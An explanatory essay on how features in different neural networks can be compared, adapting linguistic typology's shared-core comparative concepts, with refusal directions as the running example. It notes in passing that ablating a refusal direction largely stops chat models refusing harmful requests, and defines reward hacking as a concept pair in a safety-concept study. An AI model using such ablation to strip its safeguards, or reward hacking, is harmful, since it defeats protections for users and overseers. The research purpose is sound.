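# Comparing features across neural networks through shared concept definitions

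## What is a feature, and why can two models' features not be compared directly?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Its central idea is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally. Researchers have reported features for the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement and whether a request should be refused. They often also claim that the same feature is present in more than one model, which we can call a recurrence claim. But every model has its own internal coordinates and sorts its inputs in its own way, so it is unclear what "the same feature" means. One proposal, modeled on how linguists compare the grammars of different languages, is to define a small core of the concept identically for every model and then measure how each model's own category relates to that core.

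*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts a "refusal direction" from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, and adds it to the model's internal state to induce refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) decompose the refusal direction of another model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. When they added a related direction while the model answered questions about itself, it still refused, but it talked about harm rather than about being a language model. We can't tell from the shared name, or from the vectors themselves, whether the two papers found the same thing.

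### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the entrance to layer *l*, counting from zero, it is the sum of 2*l* + 1 contributions, which are the token's embedding and the outputs of the two blocks in each earlier layer (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, 2026). The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. We can treat them as a vector *h*, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

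An individual entry rarely stands for just one concept. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), describes how one neuron (a single unit inside a feed-forward block) often responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs, because models encode many concepts in combinations of neurons. The working hypothesis is therefore that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, so that moving *h* along that direction means more of the concept.

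Suppose a researcher has a concept in mind and wants its direction. The usual recipe is the difference in means. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record *h* at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

*r* = (mean of *h* over harmful prompts) − (mean of *h* over harmless prompts)

The result is a feature vector, a direction in one model's activations that is tied to a concept the researcher named in advance. Finding this vector takes little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 prompts of each kind.

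Two common ways to intervene with such a vector are steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along it, *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*, with *r* first scaled to length one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the source of the term "refusal direction", reports that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was ablated and refused harmless ones when it was added.

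Researchers can also use a vector to detect a concept. A linear probe is a set of weights *w*, one per dimension, that turns an activation *h* into a score *w* · *h*. Researchers choose the weights so that the score separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The standard measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product *a* · *b* divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

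Even within one model, these tools give different directions for the same concept. The difference in means points from the centre of one group of examples to the centre of the other. A good probe's direction differs from this because the probe gives less weight to directions in which examples within a group vary widely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.46 between the two directions for refusal in one small model, though chance would give about 0.02 in that model's 2,048 dimensions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference in means as those that probed best.

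A feature's direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT from eleven kinds of request, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering along any of the eleven raised refusals in nearly the same way. Even within one model, where cosines are meaningful, a middling cosine therefore doesn't show whether two vectors have the same effect.

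All of this starts from a concept that somebody chose, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without one. It is a small second network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns *h* into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from that list. Each place in the list is a latent, and each latent has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. The whole collection of latents is called a dictionary. In one dictionary of 16,384 latents for the model Gemma-3-27B, about 22 are active on an average text. After training, a person or another model names a latent by looking at the texts on which it was active.

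### Why the vectors cannot be lined up

The most obvious obstacle is that models can have different widths. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has 512 numbers in its residual stream, and the small model with the two refusal directions has 2,048. The cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined, because a dot product requires two lists of the same length.

Direct comparison also fails when the two models have equal widths, but the failure is harder to notice. For example, suppose a toy network has two hidden dimensions and refuses whenever its output score exceeds 2. Someone then makes a copy, rotates its hidden space by 90 degrees, and rotates the output weights to match.

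| | Original network | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, harmful prompts | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Mean activation, harmless prompts | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Output weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Score, harmful prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Score, harmless prompts | 1 | 1 |

The original network and its rotated copy give the same score on every input and refuse the same prompts, but their refusal vectors have a cosine of 0 because the copy was rotated by 90 degrees. A rotation of 60 degrees would have given a cosine of 0.5, and a rotation of 180 degrees would have given −1. The cosine measures only the angle of rotation and gives no information about refusal.

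The same reasoning applies to larger networks. A transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, multiplies its input by one set of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second set. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a rotation *Q* is applied to the residual stream, it can be undone in the first set of weights and reapplied in the second, so the nonlinear function receives the same numbers as before. The step that rescales activations between blocks must also be compatible with the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the common version, RMSNorm, is compatible because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Another version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction and breaks the exact symmetry. *Independence Tests for Language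 Models* (2025) proves that a language model with suitably rotated weights has the same outputs as the original, and treats this as a practical concern because someone could use it to disguise a copied model.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that training produces favoured axes in practice, an effect that researchers attribute to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Real models may therefore not be arbitrary rotations of each other, but favoured axes within each model would not make the seventh axis of one model correspond to the seventh axis of another.

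McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that share architecture and training data but were trained independently. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the first copy's activations and applied it to those of the others. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. From the third of the six layers onwards, the autoencoder scored below 0 on the other copies. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of copies, using their activations on the same texts, and the same autoencoder's score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Much of the apparent mismatch was therefore a difference of coordinates. Some mismatch remained, since even after the rotation the response strengths of individual latents correlated between copies at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average.

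McCann also makes a stronger claim, that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Another of his results seems to conflict with this. The decoder directions of the separately trained dictionaries match at an average cosine above 0.9 with no rotation applied, whereas two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04. He concludes that decoder cosines are a misleading measure. The dictionaries may also share something that does not come from the models. The borrowed autoencoder fails whichever explanation is right, but the claim about randomness still needs independent confirmation because it comes from a single author and was tested on small models.

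Layers do not correspond across models either. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, measured how two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, respond to the grammatical constructs of Python and Rust. The responses specific to a construct peak around layers 17 to 19 in the first model and at layers 6 to 7 in the second. Comparing layer 17 in both would therefore match the first model's peak with a layer well past the second's. Wilam also points out that two models' dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, so latent 3041 in one has no particular relation to latent 3041 in the other. Some researchers address this by training one dictionary on several models at once, which raises other difficulties.

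The natural fix is to fit a map between the two spaces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such a map to argue that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on neutral text unrelated to the concepts under study, so that the map could not simply learn the answer. A probe carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy. These findings make it hard to be purely sceptical about whether features recur across models. But as Sadeghi and Becker note, the results show what a direction does in the second model, which is weaker than showing that the two models represent the concept identically. A transferred probe can work well even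 when the second model's category is much broader or narrower than the first's.

### Why equal labels do not help

If features cannot be compared by their coordinates, perhaps they can be compared by their labels. For example, two latents, one from each model, might be matched because both are labeled "refusal".

The weakness comes from how labels are made. In the usual automatic procedure, a language model receives the few texts that most activate a unit and writes a short phrase for what they share. Feldhus and Kopf report that these phrases tend to be too broad, and that they vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. They also describe an early large test that scored labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL by having a second model predict each neuron's activations from its label alone. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

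A single-phrase label can also hide the fact that a unit responds to several categories. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sorted the texts that activate a unit into five clusters and labelled each cluster separately. One neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had tentatively described as representing one concept, responded to quantities and time periods and also to indefinite articles. They then tested labels by generating texts that fit them and checking whether the unit was more active on those texts than on random ones. For the sparse autoencoder latents they tested, in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model, no labelling method exceeded an average AUROC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

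In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether a latent labelled for some content still responds when the same content appears in another form. Serbian suits this test because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and text can be converted mechanically between the two without changing the language, wording or meaning. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, then added rewordings checked by native speakers, as well as unrelated sentences as a control. Karne ran them all through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents.

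Karne tested only latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. Karne then counted how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
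| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated English sentence | 78.3% | 94.5% |

The last row confirms that the latents are selective. At layer 53 they failed to activate on an average of 30.1 per cent of Serbian versions, about four times the rate for reworded English. Some of that gap comes from the test's design, because a reworded English sentence resembles the English sentence used to select the latent. Karne therefore treats the cross-language rates as upper bounds. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is not affected, because neither script was used in the selection. For instance, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but inactive on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

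Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label fitted the latent's most activating texts at least partly in 92 per cent of cases, but the labelled concept was present in only 58 per cent of the sentences that the latent had missed. In the other 42 per cent, the latent had been active in English and Russian on a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept. This somewhat weakens the idea that the model loses the concept in Serbian. It is a bigger problem for using labels as a shared basis for comparison, because the latent leaves out cases that the label covers and includes cases that it does not. The inspection had one annotator, who could see the layer and the script, and the tests of labels covered only models of the Gemma family. A more general latent may also become active where the expected one is inactive.

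Two models' dictionaries might each have a latent labelled "refusal". One is active when the model declines a dangerous request in English, while the other is active in those cases and also whenever the model responds that it does not know an answer. Both labels could be fair summaries of the top examples, but the categories would still differ, and nobody could tell from the labels. Detecting the difference requires running both models on the same cases, sorted by a criterion that refers to neither model's coordinates and neither latent's label. Linguists face much the same problem with words like "adjective" and "dative", and they call a concept made for this purpose a comparative concept.

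## What is a shared-core definition?

Well into the nineteenth century, grammarians often used the six cases of Latin to describe languages without case endings. In English, they called *John* nominative or accusative, *to John* dative, *of John* genitive, *from John* ablative and *o John* vocative. A reader could learn from such a grammar which phrases were acceptable, but not how English itself is organised. *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies* (Haspelmath, 2010) uses these grammars to explain why early twentieth-century structuralist linguists insisted on describing each language in its own terms.

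Their insistence created a difficulty for typology, the branch of linguistics that compares the grammars of many languages. If every language has its own categories, identified by its own criteria, it is unclear what a typologist is comparing. Linguists have argued about whether the Thai word *dii* is a verb or an adjective, and whether French *je* and *tu* are pronouns or agreement markers. Haspelmath thinks nobody can settle such disputes, because the answer depends on the criteria and each side picks the criteria that suit its general outlook. He proposes keeping two sets of concepts. Descriptive categories each belong to one language, and linguists identify them by that language's criteria. Typologists create comparative concepts, which belong to no language, to compare languages, and apply them everywhere by the same criteria.

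### Three senses of one word

The difference is easy to miss because linguists use the same words for both. Haspelmath's 2021 paper *Towards standardization of morphosyntactic terminology for general linguistics* adds a third sense and illustrates all three with the complementizer, a word like *that* in "She knows that he left".

As a comparative concept, a complementizer is a marker indicating that the clause containing it is a complement clause, roughly a clause that fills the place of an object or a subject. The definition uses "marker" rather than "word" because in many languages the equivalent of *that* seems to be part of the verb. In English, the suffix *-ing* in "She considered leaving" meets this definition because it marks "leaving" as a complement clause. But grammars of English generally treat a Complementizer as a word, and *-ing* is not a word by English criteria, so it is not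 an English Complementizer. (Typologists often capitalize the names of language-particular categories.) These conclusions are compatible because they concern different concepts. Conversely, the Latin semivowels [j] and [w] are Consonants under the rules for combining Latin sounds, but they don't meet the comparative definition of a consonant, which requires at least partial closure of the vocal tract.

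In its third sense, the term names a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone defines it. Many linguists in the generative tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that people are born with a blueprint for grammar. On this view, the blueprint contains a complementizer category, which each language realises in its own way, often without an audible word. Haspelmath compares such categories to the chemical elements in the eighteenth century, before chemists knew what underlies the variety of compounds. Linguists would discover a natural kind through research, but they need a comparative concept before that research can start.

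A shared-core definition is an instrument, so it can be more or less useful but not true or false. Haspelmath illustrates this with a dispute about Guaraní, a South American language whose nouns can carry markers of time. Rachel Nordlinger and Louisa Sadler count anything as a tense marker if it affects the temporal interpretation of the word it attaches to. Guaraní has tense on nouns by that definition, so the claim that tense occurs only on verbs is false. Judith Tonhauser's definition adds several conditions. For example, the marker must relate the time of its host word to the time of speaking, or to another time given by the context, and it must not express a change of state. Guaraní nouns have no tense by this definition, so the claim may be true. Both sides thought they were disagreeing about languages, but they were disagreeing about which definition of tense is more useful. Researchers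 who disagree about whether two networks both have a deception feature may also be disagreeing about which definition is more useful.

### The core and what lies around it

A comparative concept can deliberately cover less than the categories that researchers compare with it. Haspelmath defines a dative case as a morphological marker whose functions include marking the recipient of a physical transfer verb such as *give* or *sell*, provided that the language marks the recipient differently from the thing transferred. The Russian Dative matches this definition, and so does the Finnish Allative, despite its different name. The Nivkh Dative-Accusative does not match, despite its name, because speakers use it for a person who is made to act and not for the recipient of a gift. A category's name is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it fits the definition, as is a latent's label. Once the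 definition is fixed, linguists can test general claims, such as the claim that in every language with a dative and an accusative, the dative marker is at least as long as the accusative one.

The Russian Dative has many uses besides marking recipients, and the definition covers none of them. Haspelmath calls this kind of definition a shared-core definition because it includes only what the categories of different languages have in common. He gives several more examples, some from other linguists.

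| Comparative concept | Shared core | Beyond the core in particular languages |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | Roots that denote a thing, meaning an object or a person | Russian *vojna* ("war") and *svoboda* ("freedom") |
| Adjective | Words for gradable properties | Words such as "dead" and "blue" |
| Feminine gender | Nouns for females | Many nouns for inanimate things, in both German and Arabic |
| Dative | Markers of recipients | English *to* for destinations; the Russian Dative after certain prepositions |

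Linguists identify Russian Nouns by grammatical criteria such as inflection for case, and *vojna* ("war") meets them. No definition based on meaning would pick out the whole class. Linguists still give it the same name as classes in other languages because all of these classes include the roots for objects and persons. The linguist Greville Corbett states a similar rule for gender, that a gender is the feminine if it includes nouns for females, whether or not it also includes diminutives.

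In these examples, linguists decide whether individual cases fit the definition, such as whether a root denotes a thing or a noun denotes a female. They also decide whether a whole category, such as a gender, qualifies because it includes the cases that fit. The first decision can be exact, but the second leaves open how many of the core cases a category must include. Some categories that clearly qualify don't include them all. German has a feminine gender, for example, even though *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. Haspelmath allows for this when he writes that the definition must be precise, while the mapping of a language's category onto it varies somewhat from language to language.

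A core in this sense differs from a prototype, which is a best example of a category, such as a robin among birds. In a category built around a prototype, other members belong to a greater or lesser degree. Mark Dingemanse, another linguist, has written that typological definitions generally aim at a phenomenon's centre of gravity and do not list necessary and sufficient properties. Haspelmath rejects this, arguing that without such a list, linguists could not decide whether a doubtful case counts or build a database that records the same property across a sample of languages. He adds that prototypes were an idea about categories in an individual's mind, whereas a category that spans languages is not in any speaker's mind. By his definition, the Russian word for war is not even a poor example of a noun in the comparative sense, although it is an ordinary Russian Noun.

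This precision limits the comparison to what falls within the core. A study of feminine genders does not cover inanimate Feminines in German. Similarly, Haspelmath defines the subject partly through the "breaker" or "killer" of verbs like *break* and *kill*, so a study that uses his definition does not cover the person who does the liking in a sentence with *like*. He does not see this as a problem, but he warns readers to keep it in mind when they evaluate claims, and he notes that comparing the rest requires finer-grained concepts.

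Haspelmath (2016) defends partial comparison more generally in *The challenge of making language description and comparison mutually beneficial*, a reply to critics. He argues that a comparison cannot aim at completeness, as the description of a single language must. He discusses a proposed definition of relative clauses that requires them to express an action. This leaves out "the woman who knows the answer", since knowing is not an action. He considers the loss harmless because such clauses have no special properties in English. That is a good reason, but it depends on a fact about English that somebody had to check. If the cases outside the core had behaved differently from those inside it, a result about the core would have been a poor guide to the whole category.

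### Redefining a term that people already use

Most terms worth defining are already in use, and Haspelmath prefers to give them a precise meaning rather than replace them. He calls the result a retro-definition. It should cover the core of the phenomenon as linguists generally understand it, and at least 80 per cent of the cases to which they have applied the term, without including too many cases they would traditionally exclude. Full coverage is often impossible because traditional usage is somewhat inconsistent. Every technical term in the definition must also be defined, down to notions basic enough to leave undefined.

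He also wants definitions to be as simple as possible, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. For instance, he defines a marker as a bound form (one that cannot occur in isolation) that is not a root. This is easy to apply, but it includes *however* and *basically*, which linguists would not consider typical markers. Some terms are harder to define simply. To define a gender system so that it excludes the numeral classifiers of East Asian languages, which are very similar to gender markers, he has to coin a new term and also sets an upper limit of 20 classes, which he admits is arbitrary.

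Haspelmath recommends abandoning a term when no definition would cover most of its uses. His examples are *inflection*, *finite* and *clitic*. Andrew Spencer and Ana Luís wrote a book on clitics and admitted at the end that they had found no definition that fits all and only the phenomena they discussed. Haspelmath suggests that those phenomena may have nothing in common except the label.

He does not derive the figure of 80 per cent or count the uses of the terms he defines, and it is unclear what should count as a use. If every word that grammarians have called a noun is one use, "a root that denotes a thing" may well fail the test, because many nouns are like *war* and *freedom*. The definition passes easily if each language's noun class is one use, because these classes all include roots for objects and persons. His examples make sense only if we count classes. The same choice arises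 for "refusal", since we could count the individual responses that people call refusals or the features that researchers have given that name.

### Objections

Much of the criticism concerns Haspelmath's claim that comparative concepts and descriptive categories are different kinds of entity. He says that the Russian Dative matches the concept "dative" but does not instantiate it, because the Russian category has many more properties than the definition mentions. Reiner (2021) replies in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* that instances always have more properties than the category they belong to. She defines a category as a set of at least one property, and says that B instantiates A if B has all of A's properties and at least one more. The Russian Dative does instantiate "dative" under this definition, just as two very different books can both be linguistic monographs,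 and a comparative concept is an abstract category that applies to more than one language.

Haspelmath had anticipated such a hierarchy and thought it would obscure matters, because categories cut across one another. The Relative case of Eskimo languages marks both the agent of a transitive clause and the possessor of a noun, so it would be both a kind of ergative and a kind of genitive. Reiner accepts this and lets a category inherit properties from several parent categories. She seems to be right about the logic, but this changes little in practice. The Russian Dative passes the same test whether we say that it matches the concept or instantiates it. Either way, we can't conclude from the test that the Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative share anything further.

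Reiner's criticisms of particular definitions are more damaging. Haspelmath defines an adjective as a word that denotes a descriptive property and that speakers can use to narrow the reference of a noun. He adds the second condition to exclude words like *beauty*. In Eastern Ojibwa, the word for "tall" behaves like a verb and needs a relative marker to modify a noun, as if one said "a man who talls". Typologists still count it as an adjective. But Reiner points out that if a word can use another element to modify a noun and still qualify, then *beauty* also qualifies, because English speakers can say "women of beauty".

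Reiner also shows that a definition can favor one analysis over another without its author noticing. An ergative case marks the agent of a transitive clause differently from the single participant of an intransitive one. Haspelmath presents his definition of it as neutral between R. M. W. Dixon's and Cliff Goddard's analyses of Australian languages. In one such language, Yankunytjatjara, common nouns mark this difference but pronouns do not. Dixon's analysis restricts the ergative to the nouns, while Goddard's, on one reading, gives the pronouns an ergative too. Because Haspelmath's definition requires a difference in form, she concludes that it restricts the ergative exactly as Dixon's analysis does. Better wording could repair the definition of the adjective, and for the ergative it would be enough to admit that the definition is not neutral. Still, both cases show that a definition that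 looks precise may need testing on awkward examples before anyone uses it for counting.

In *Theories of language, language comparison, and grammatical description*, Lieb criticizes the logical form of Haspelmath's scheme, using Haspelmath's definition of serial verb constructions as his main example. He argues that comparative terms should name a relation between an expression and a language, so that a marker is a dative in Russian or in Finnish rather than simply a dative. He also argues that Haspelmath mistakes empirical statements about a language's category for definitions of it, and neglects the role of theories of language in the scheme. Lieb does not reject the scheme, but proposes ten revisions.

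The first two faults are easy to repair, and the repairs matter even more for networks. A vector is a refusal feature only in a particular model, at a particular layer. If a researcher selects a latent because it is active on refusals, its activity on those refusals cannot also count as a finding about it.

Himmelmann (2021), in *Against trivializing language description (and comparison)*, doubts that anyone can describe a language using only criteria internal to it. He works on Wooi, a language of Indonesian New Guinea in which a pronoun can follow a noun phrase. To analyse these pronouns, he compared them with similar forms in other languages, including Papuan Malay and Nama, which is spoken in Africa, and took a checklist of properties to look for from the literature on those forms. Description and comparison therefore rely on the same properties, such as position and meaning. If they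 did not, he argues, comparison would have no empirical content.

Himmelmann quotes Haspelmath's 2018 reply to earlier critics. Haspelmath conceded that linguists make both sorts of concept, but argued that speakers must have categories of some kind to use language productively, whereas comparative concepts would not exist without comparative linguists. Himmelmann thinks this makes things worse, because he sees little value in a comparison that rests on nothing outside the linguist. The worry seems overstated. Linguists choose what "dative" means but still have to find out whether Finnish has one, just as people chose the length of the metre but still have to measure a mountain's height. The remaining problem is that a freely chosen definition may combine properties that rarely occur together, and the results would then be correct but uninteresting.

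Generative linguists object more fundamentally, because they hold that the categories are real and that research should discover them instead of stipulating substitutes. Haspelmath answers that if languages drew on a limited set of universal categories, decades of work should have converged on that set, and it has not. Even linguists who believe the categories are innate cannot observe mental grammars directly, so they still need criteria for deciding what counts as a subject. Haspelmath adds that a generative linguist must simultaneously work out the universal categories, the right analysis of each language and the generalisations across languages.

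These are good reasons not to base a comparison on natural kinds, but they do not show that there are none. In his own analogy, the elements existed even though eighteenth-century chemists had not yet found them. Haspelmath also grants that nouns, verbs and demonstratives, among others, tend to be quite similar across languages. Following Matthew Dryer, he explains this by shared functions. For example, people everywhere tend to refer to lasting things and report passing events. A shared-core definition works whichever explanation is right, because researchers only need to be able to apply it to every case.

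Croft, in *Comparative Concepts*, calls comparative concepts kinds, meaning that membership depends on inherent properties, so an expression of any language at any time can qualify. He does not mean that nature drew the boundary, so he does not contradict Haspelmath. He considers the English Adjective class a historical individual, comparable to a biological population, rather than a kind. It arose at some point in the history of English, continues because speakers reuse it, and will one day end. According to Croft, generative linguists agree that comparative concepts are kinds, but they regard the categories of particular languages as those same kinds. He has separate historical concepts for what languages inherit from a common ancestor, such as the related words *bone* in English and *Bein* in German, and networks can also share ancestors.

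Croft also separates what an expression does from how a language builds it. A relative clause construction is any form that uses an action to modify a noun, and placing the noun inside the clause is one strategy for building it. Researchers could similarly define refusal by what a network does, then record how each network represents it internally.

### From grammars to networks

No published work appears to apply Haspelmath's terms to neural networks, so the correspondences in the table are a proposal. Interpretability researchers already follow parts of the procedure, for instance when they run the same labelled prompts through several models. These prompts serve much the same purpose as the translated texts and pictures that typologists use to elicit comparable expressions from speakers of different languages.

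| Term | In linguistics | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative concept | "Dative", applied to every language by the same criteria | "Refusal", applied to every model by criteria that mention no model's internals |
| Shared-core definition | Marking the recipient of a verb like *give* | A precise condition on prompts or responses that covers only what the models' categories have in common |
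| Descriptive category | The Russian Dative | Model-particular category: the cases that one model's own feature groups together |
| Natural kind | An innate category of human grammar | A category that exists before anyone defines it and that different models come to represent |
| Match | The Finnish Allative marks recipients | Mapping: the measured relation between the core and one model's category |
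| Uses outside the core | Inanimate Feminines in German | Unmapped remainder: whatever the shared definition does not cover |

The analogy is weak for the particular categories, because linguists have to infer them from usage. Croft identifies English Adjectives by the slots they fit, as in *a tall tree*, *That tree is tall*, *taller* and *very tall*. Linguists cannot observe the category in a speaker's brain, or remove it and see which sentences the speaker can no longer produce. With a network, researchers can record activations on thousands of inputs, then ablate or steer a feature to test what it does. They can therefore quantify the mapping, whereas typologists usually just judge whether a category matches.

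Better access also brings difficulties that typologists mostly avoid. Dryer observes that grammatical relations within a single language are usually quite discrete. A network's score along a direction is continuous, so someone has to choose a cutoff before the category has any members. It is also less certain that the category belongs to the model. A latent may partly reflect how researchers trained the dictionary. A difference-in-means vector depends on prompts that a researcher has already sorted into harmful and harmless, so the researcher's concept has helped produce the category it is supposed to measure. Himmelmann's doubt about purely internal description applies fully to such a vector, and a fair comparison needs cases that were not used to compute the vector.

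## How is a shared definition mapped onto a model's own categories?

To map a shared definition onto a model, researchers sort a set of cases by the definition, sort the same cases by the model's own feature, and compare the results. Each step is routine in interpretability. The most important requirement is that researchers settle the definition and judge the cases before they look inside any model.

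1. Write the definition and its contrast. Subtracting compliant answers from refusals gives one direction, and subtracting admissions of ignorance gives another, so the definition must name both sides.
2. Build one set of test cases. People, or a language model that is not under study, judge each case by the definition alone. The set should include near misses, such as answers that carry heavy warnings but still help.
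3. Run every model on all the cases and record the activations.
4. Find the feature in each model, using only some of the cases. It can be a direction, from a difference in means or a probe, or one or more latents from a dictionary.
5. Set a threshold on the feature's score, by the same rule in every model. The cases that score above it form the model-particular category.
6. Take cases that played no part in steps 4 and 5, and measure how the category relates to the core.
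7. Steer or ablate the feature, and check whether the behaviour in the definition changes.

Step 6 gives two figures for each model:

coverage = (core cases in the model's category) ÷ (all core cases)

excess = (non-core cases in the model's category) ÷ (all cases in the model's category)

Coverage is the same as recall, and excess is one minus precision. A perfect match has 100 per cent coverage and zero excess.

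Each model's threshold has to be set by the same rule because the scores have no common scale. A score of 4 along one model's direction means nothing in another model. Researchers could, for instance, set each threshold so that 90 per cent of the core cases in a calibration set pass, and then compare the excess. Lowering a threshold never reduces coverage, but it usually lets in more non-core cases. Picking each threshold by hand could therefore make two models look more or less alike than they are.

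A fairly small set of cases shared by every model can also support a comparison that a much larger amount of unpaired data can't. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two goals that researchers often treat as one: translating one system's activations into another's, and matching the two systems' concepts one to one. Sparse autoencoders they trained for one goal did not reliably achieve the other. They also tried matching only the overall distributions of activations, ignoring which activations came from the same input. On real data this failed to recover agreement on individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1 per cent of the data restored it.

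Researchers also have to decide who writes the text. If each model writes its own answers, the models' categories may differ only because their answers do. Giving every model the same transcripts avoids this problem, but a model reading a refusal is not itself refusing, so a direction that separates refusals from other transcripts may have little to do with the model's own decisions. The intervention in step 7 checks for this.

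### An invented example

Suppose two models read the same 100 answers, and 40 of them are refusals under the shared definition. The other 60 consist of 15 statements of inability ("I can't open that file"), 16 cautious but complete answers, and 29 ordinary answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Core refusals in the category | 38 | 36 |
| Statements of inability in the category | 15 | 0 |
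| Cautious but complete answers in the category | 0 | 16 |
| Size of the category | 53 | 52 |
| Coverage | 38/40 = 95% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Excess | 15/53 = 28% | 16/52 = 31% |

Both categories match the definition, much as the Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both match "dative", but they are not the same category. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the number of cases in both categories divided by the number in at least one. The two categories share 34 cases, all core, so their overlap is 34/40 = 0.85 on the core cases but 34/71 = 0.48 over all cases.

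Even the 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because it is the lowest overlap that the two categories' coverage allows. One contains 38 of the 40 core cases and the other contains 36, so they must share at least 34. They share exactly 34, which means that no core case is missing from both.

The excess figures are misleading in a different way. The 15 cases behind one and the 16 behind the other have nothing in common, even though the figures are nearly equal, so researchers need to list the kinds of case that make up the excess. Excess also depends on the test set. If the set had 30 statements of inability instead of 15, and all of them fell in model A's category, its excess would rise to 44 per cent without any change in the model. If the set had none, the excess would be zero. Coverage doesn't have this problem because it uses only core cases, but with just 40 of them it is imprecise.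 The 95 per cent confidence interval for model A's coverage runs from about 83 to 99 per cent, so these data don't show that A covers the core better than B.

Steering could then show whether the difference matters for behaviour. If adding model A's feature produces claims of inability, while adding model B's produces hedging, the two features have different effects outside the core. A researcher who tested only clear refusals and ordinary answers would miss this difference and call both "the refusal feature".

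### A study of 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, carried out much of this procedure on a large scale, though without using the linguistic terms. They wrote definitions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, in 148 classes that range from deception and moral philosophy to debugging.

Each concept is paired with an opposing concept, and a description of one or two sentences defines the contrast. In the pair "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", one agent works towards the intended objective while the other finds a way to collect the reward without achieving it. The researchers use pairs because a label alone does not determine a direction. They illustrate this with earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who obtained each emotion's vector by subtracting the average of all the other emotions. Most of the others were negative,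 so the vector for "calm" largely followed the general contrast between good and bad feelings, and it would have changed if the list of emotions had changed. Subtracting "anxious" from "calm" gives a direction that does not depend on which other emotions are in the study.

Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote the example stories. For each pair, each model invented ten setups for every combination of five languages and ten genres. It wrote two stories from each setup, one for the concept and one for its antagonist. The two stories share their characters and situation, so these should cancel when researchers subtract one average from the other. This gave 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, or 2,072,000 in all, for about $500. In practice, what counted as an example of each description therefore depended on the two writing models.

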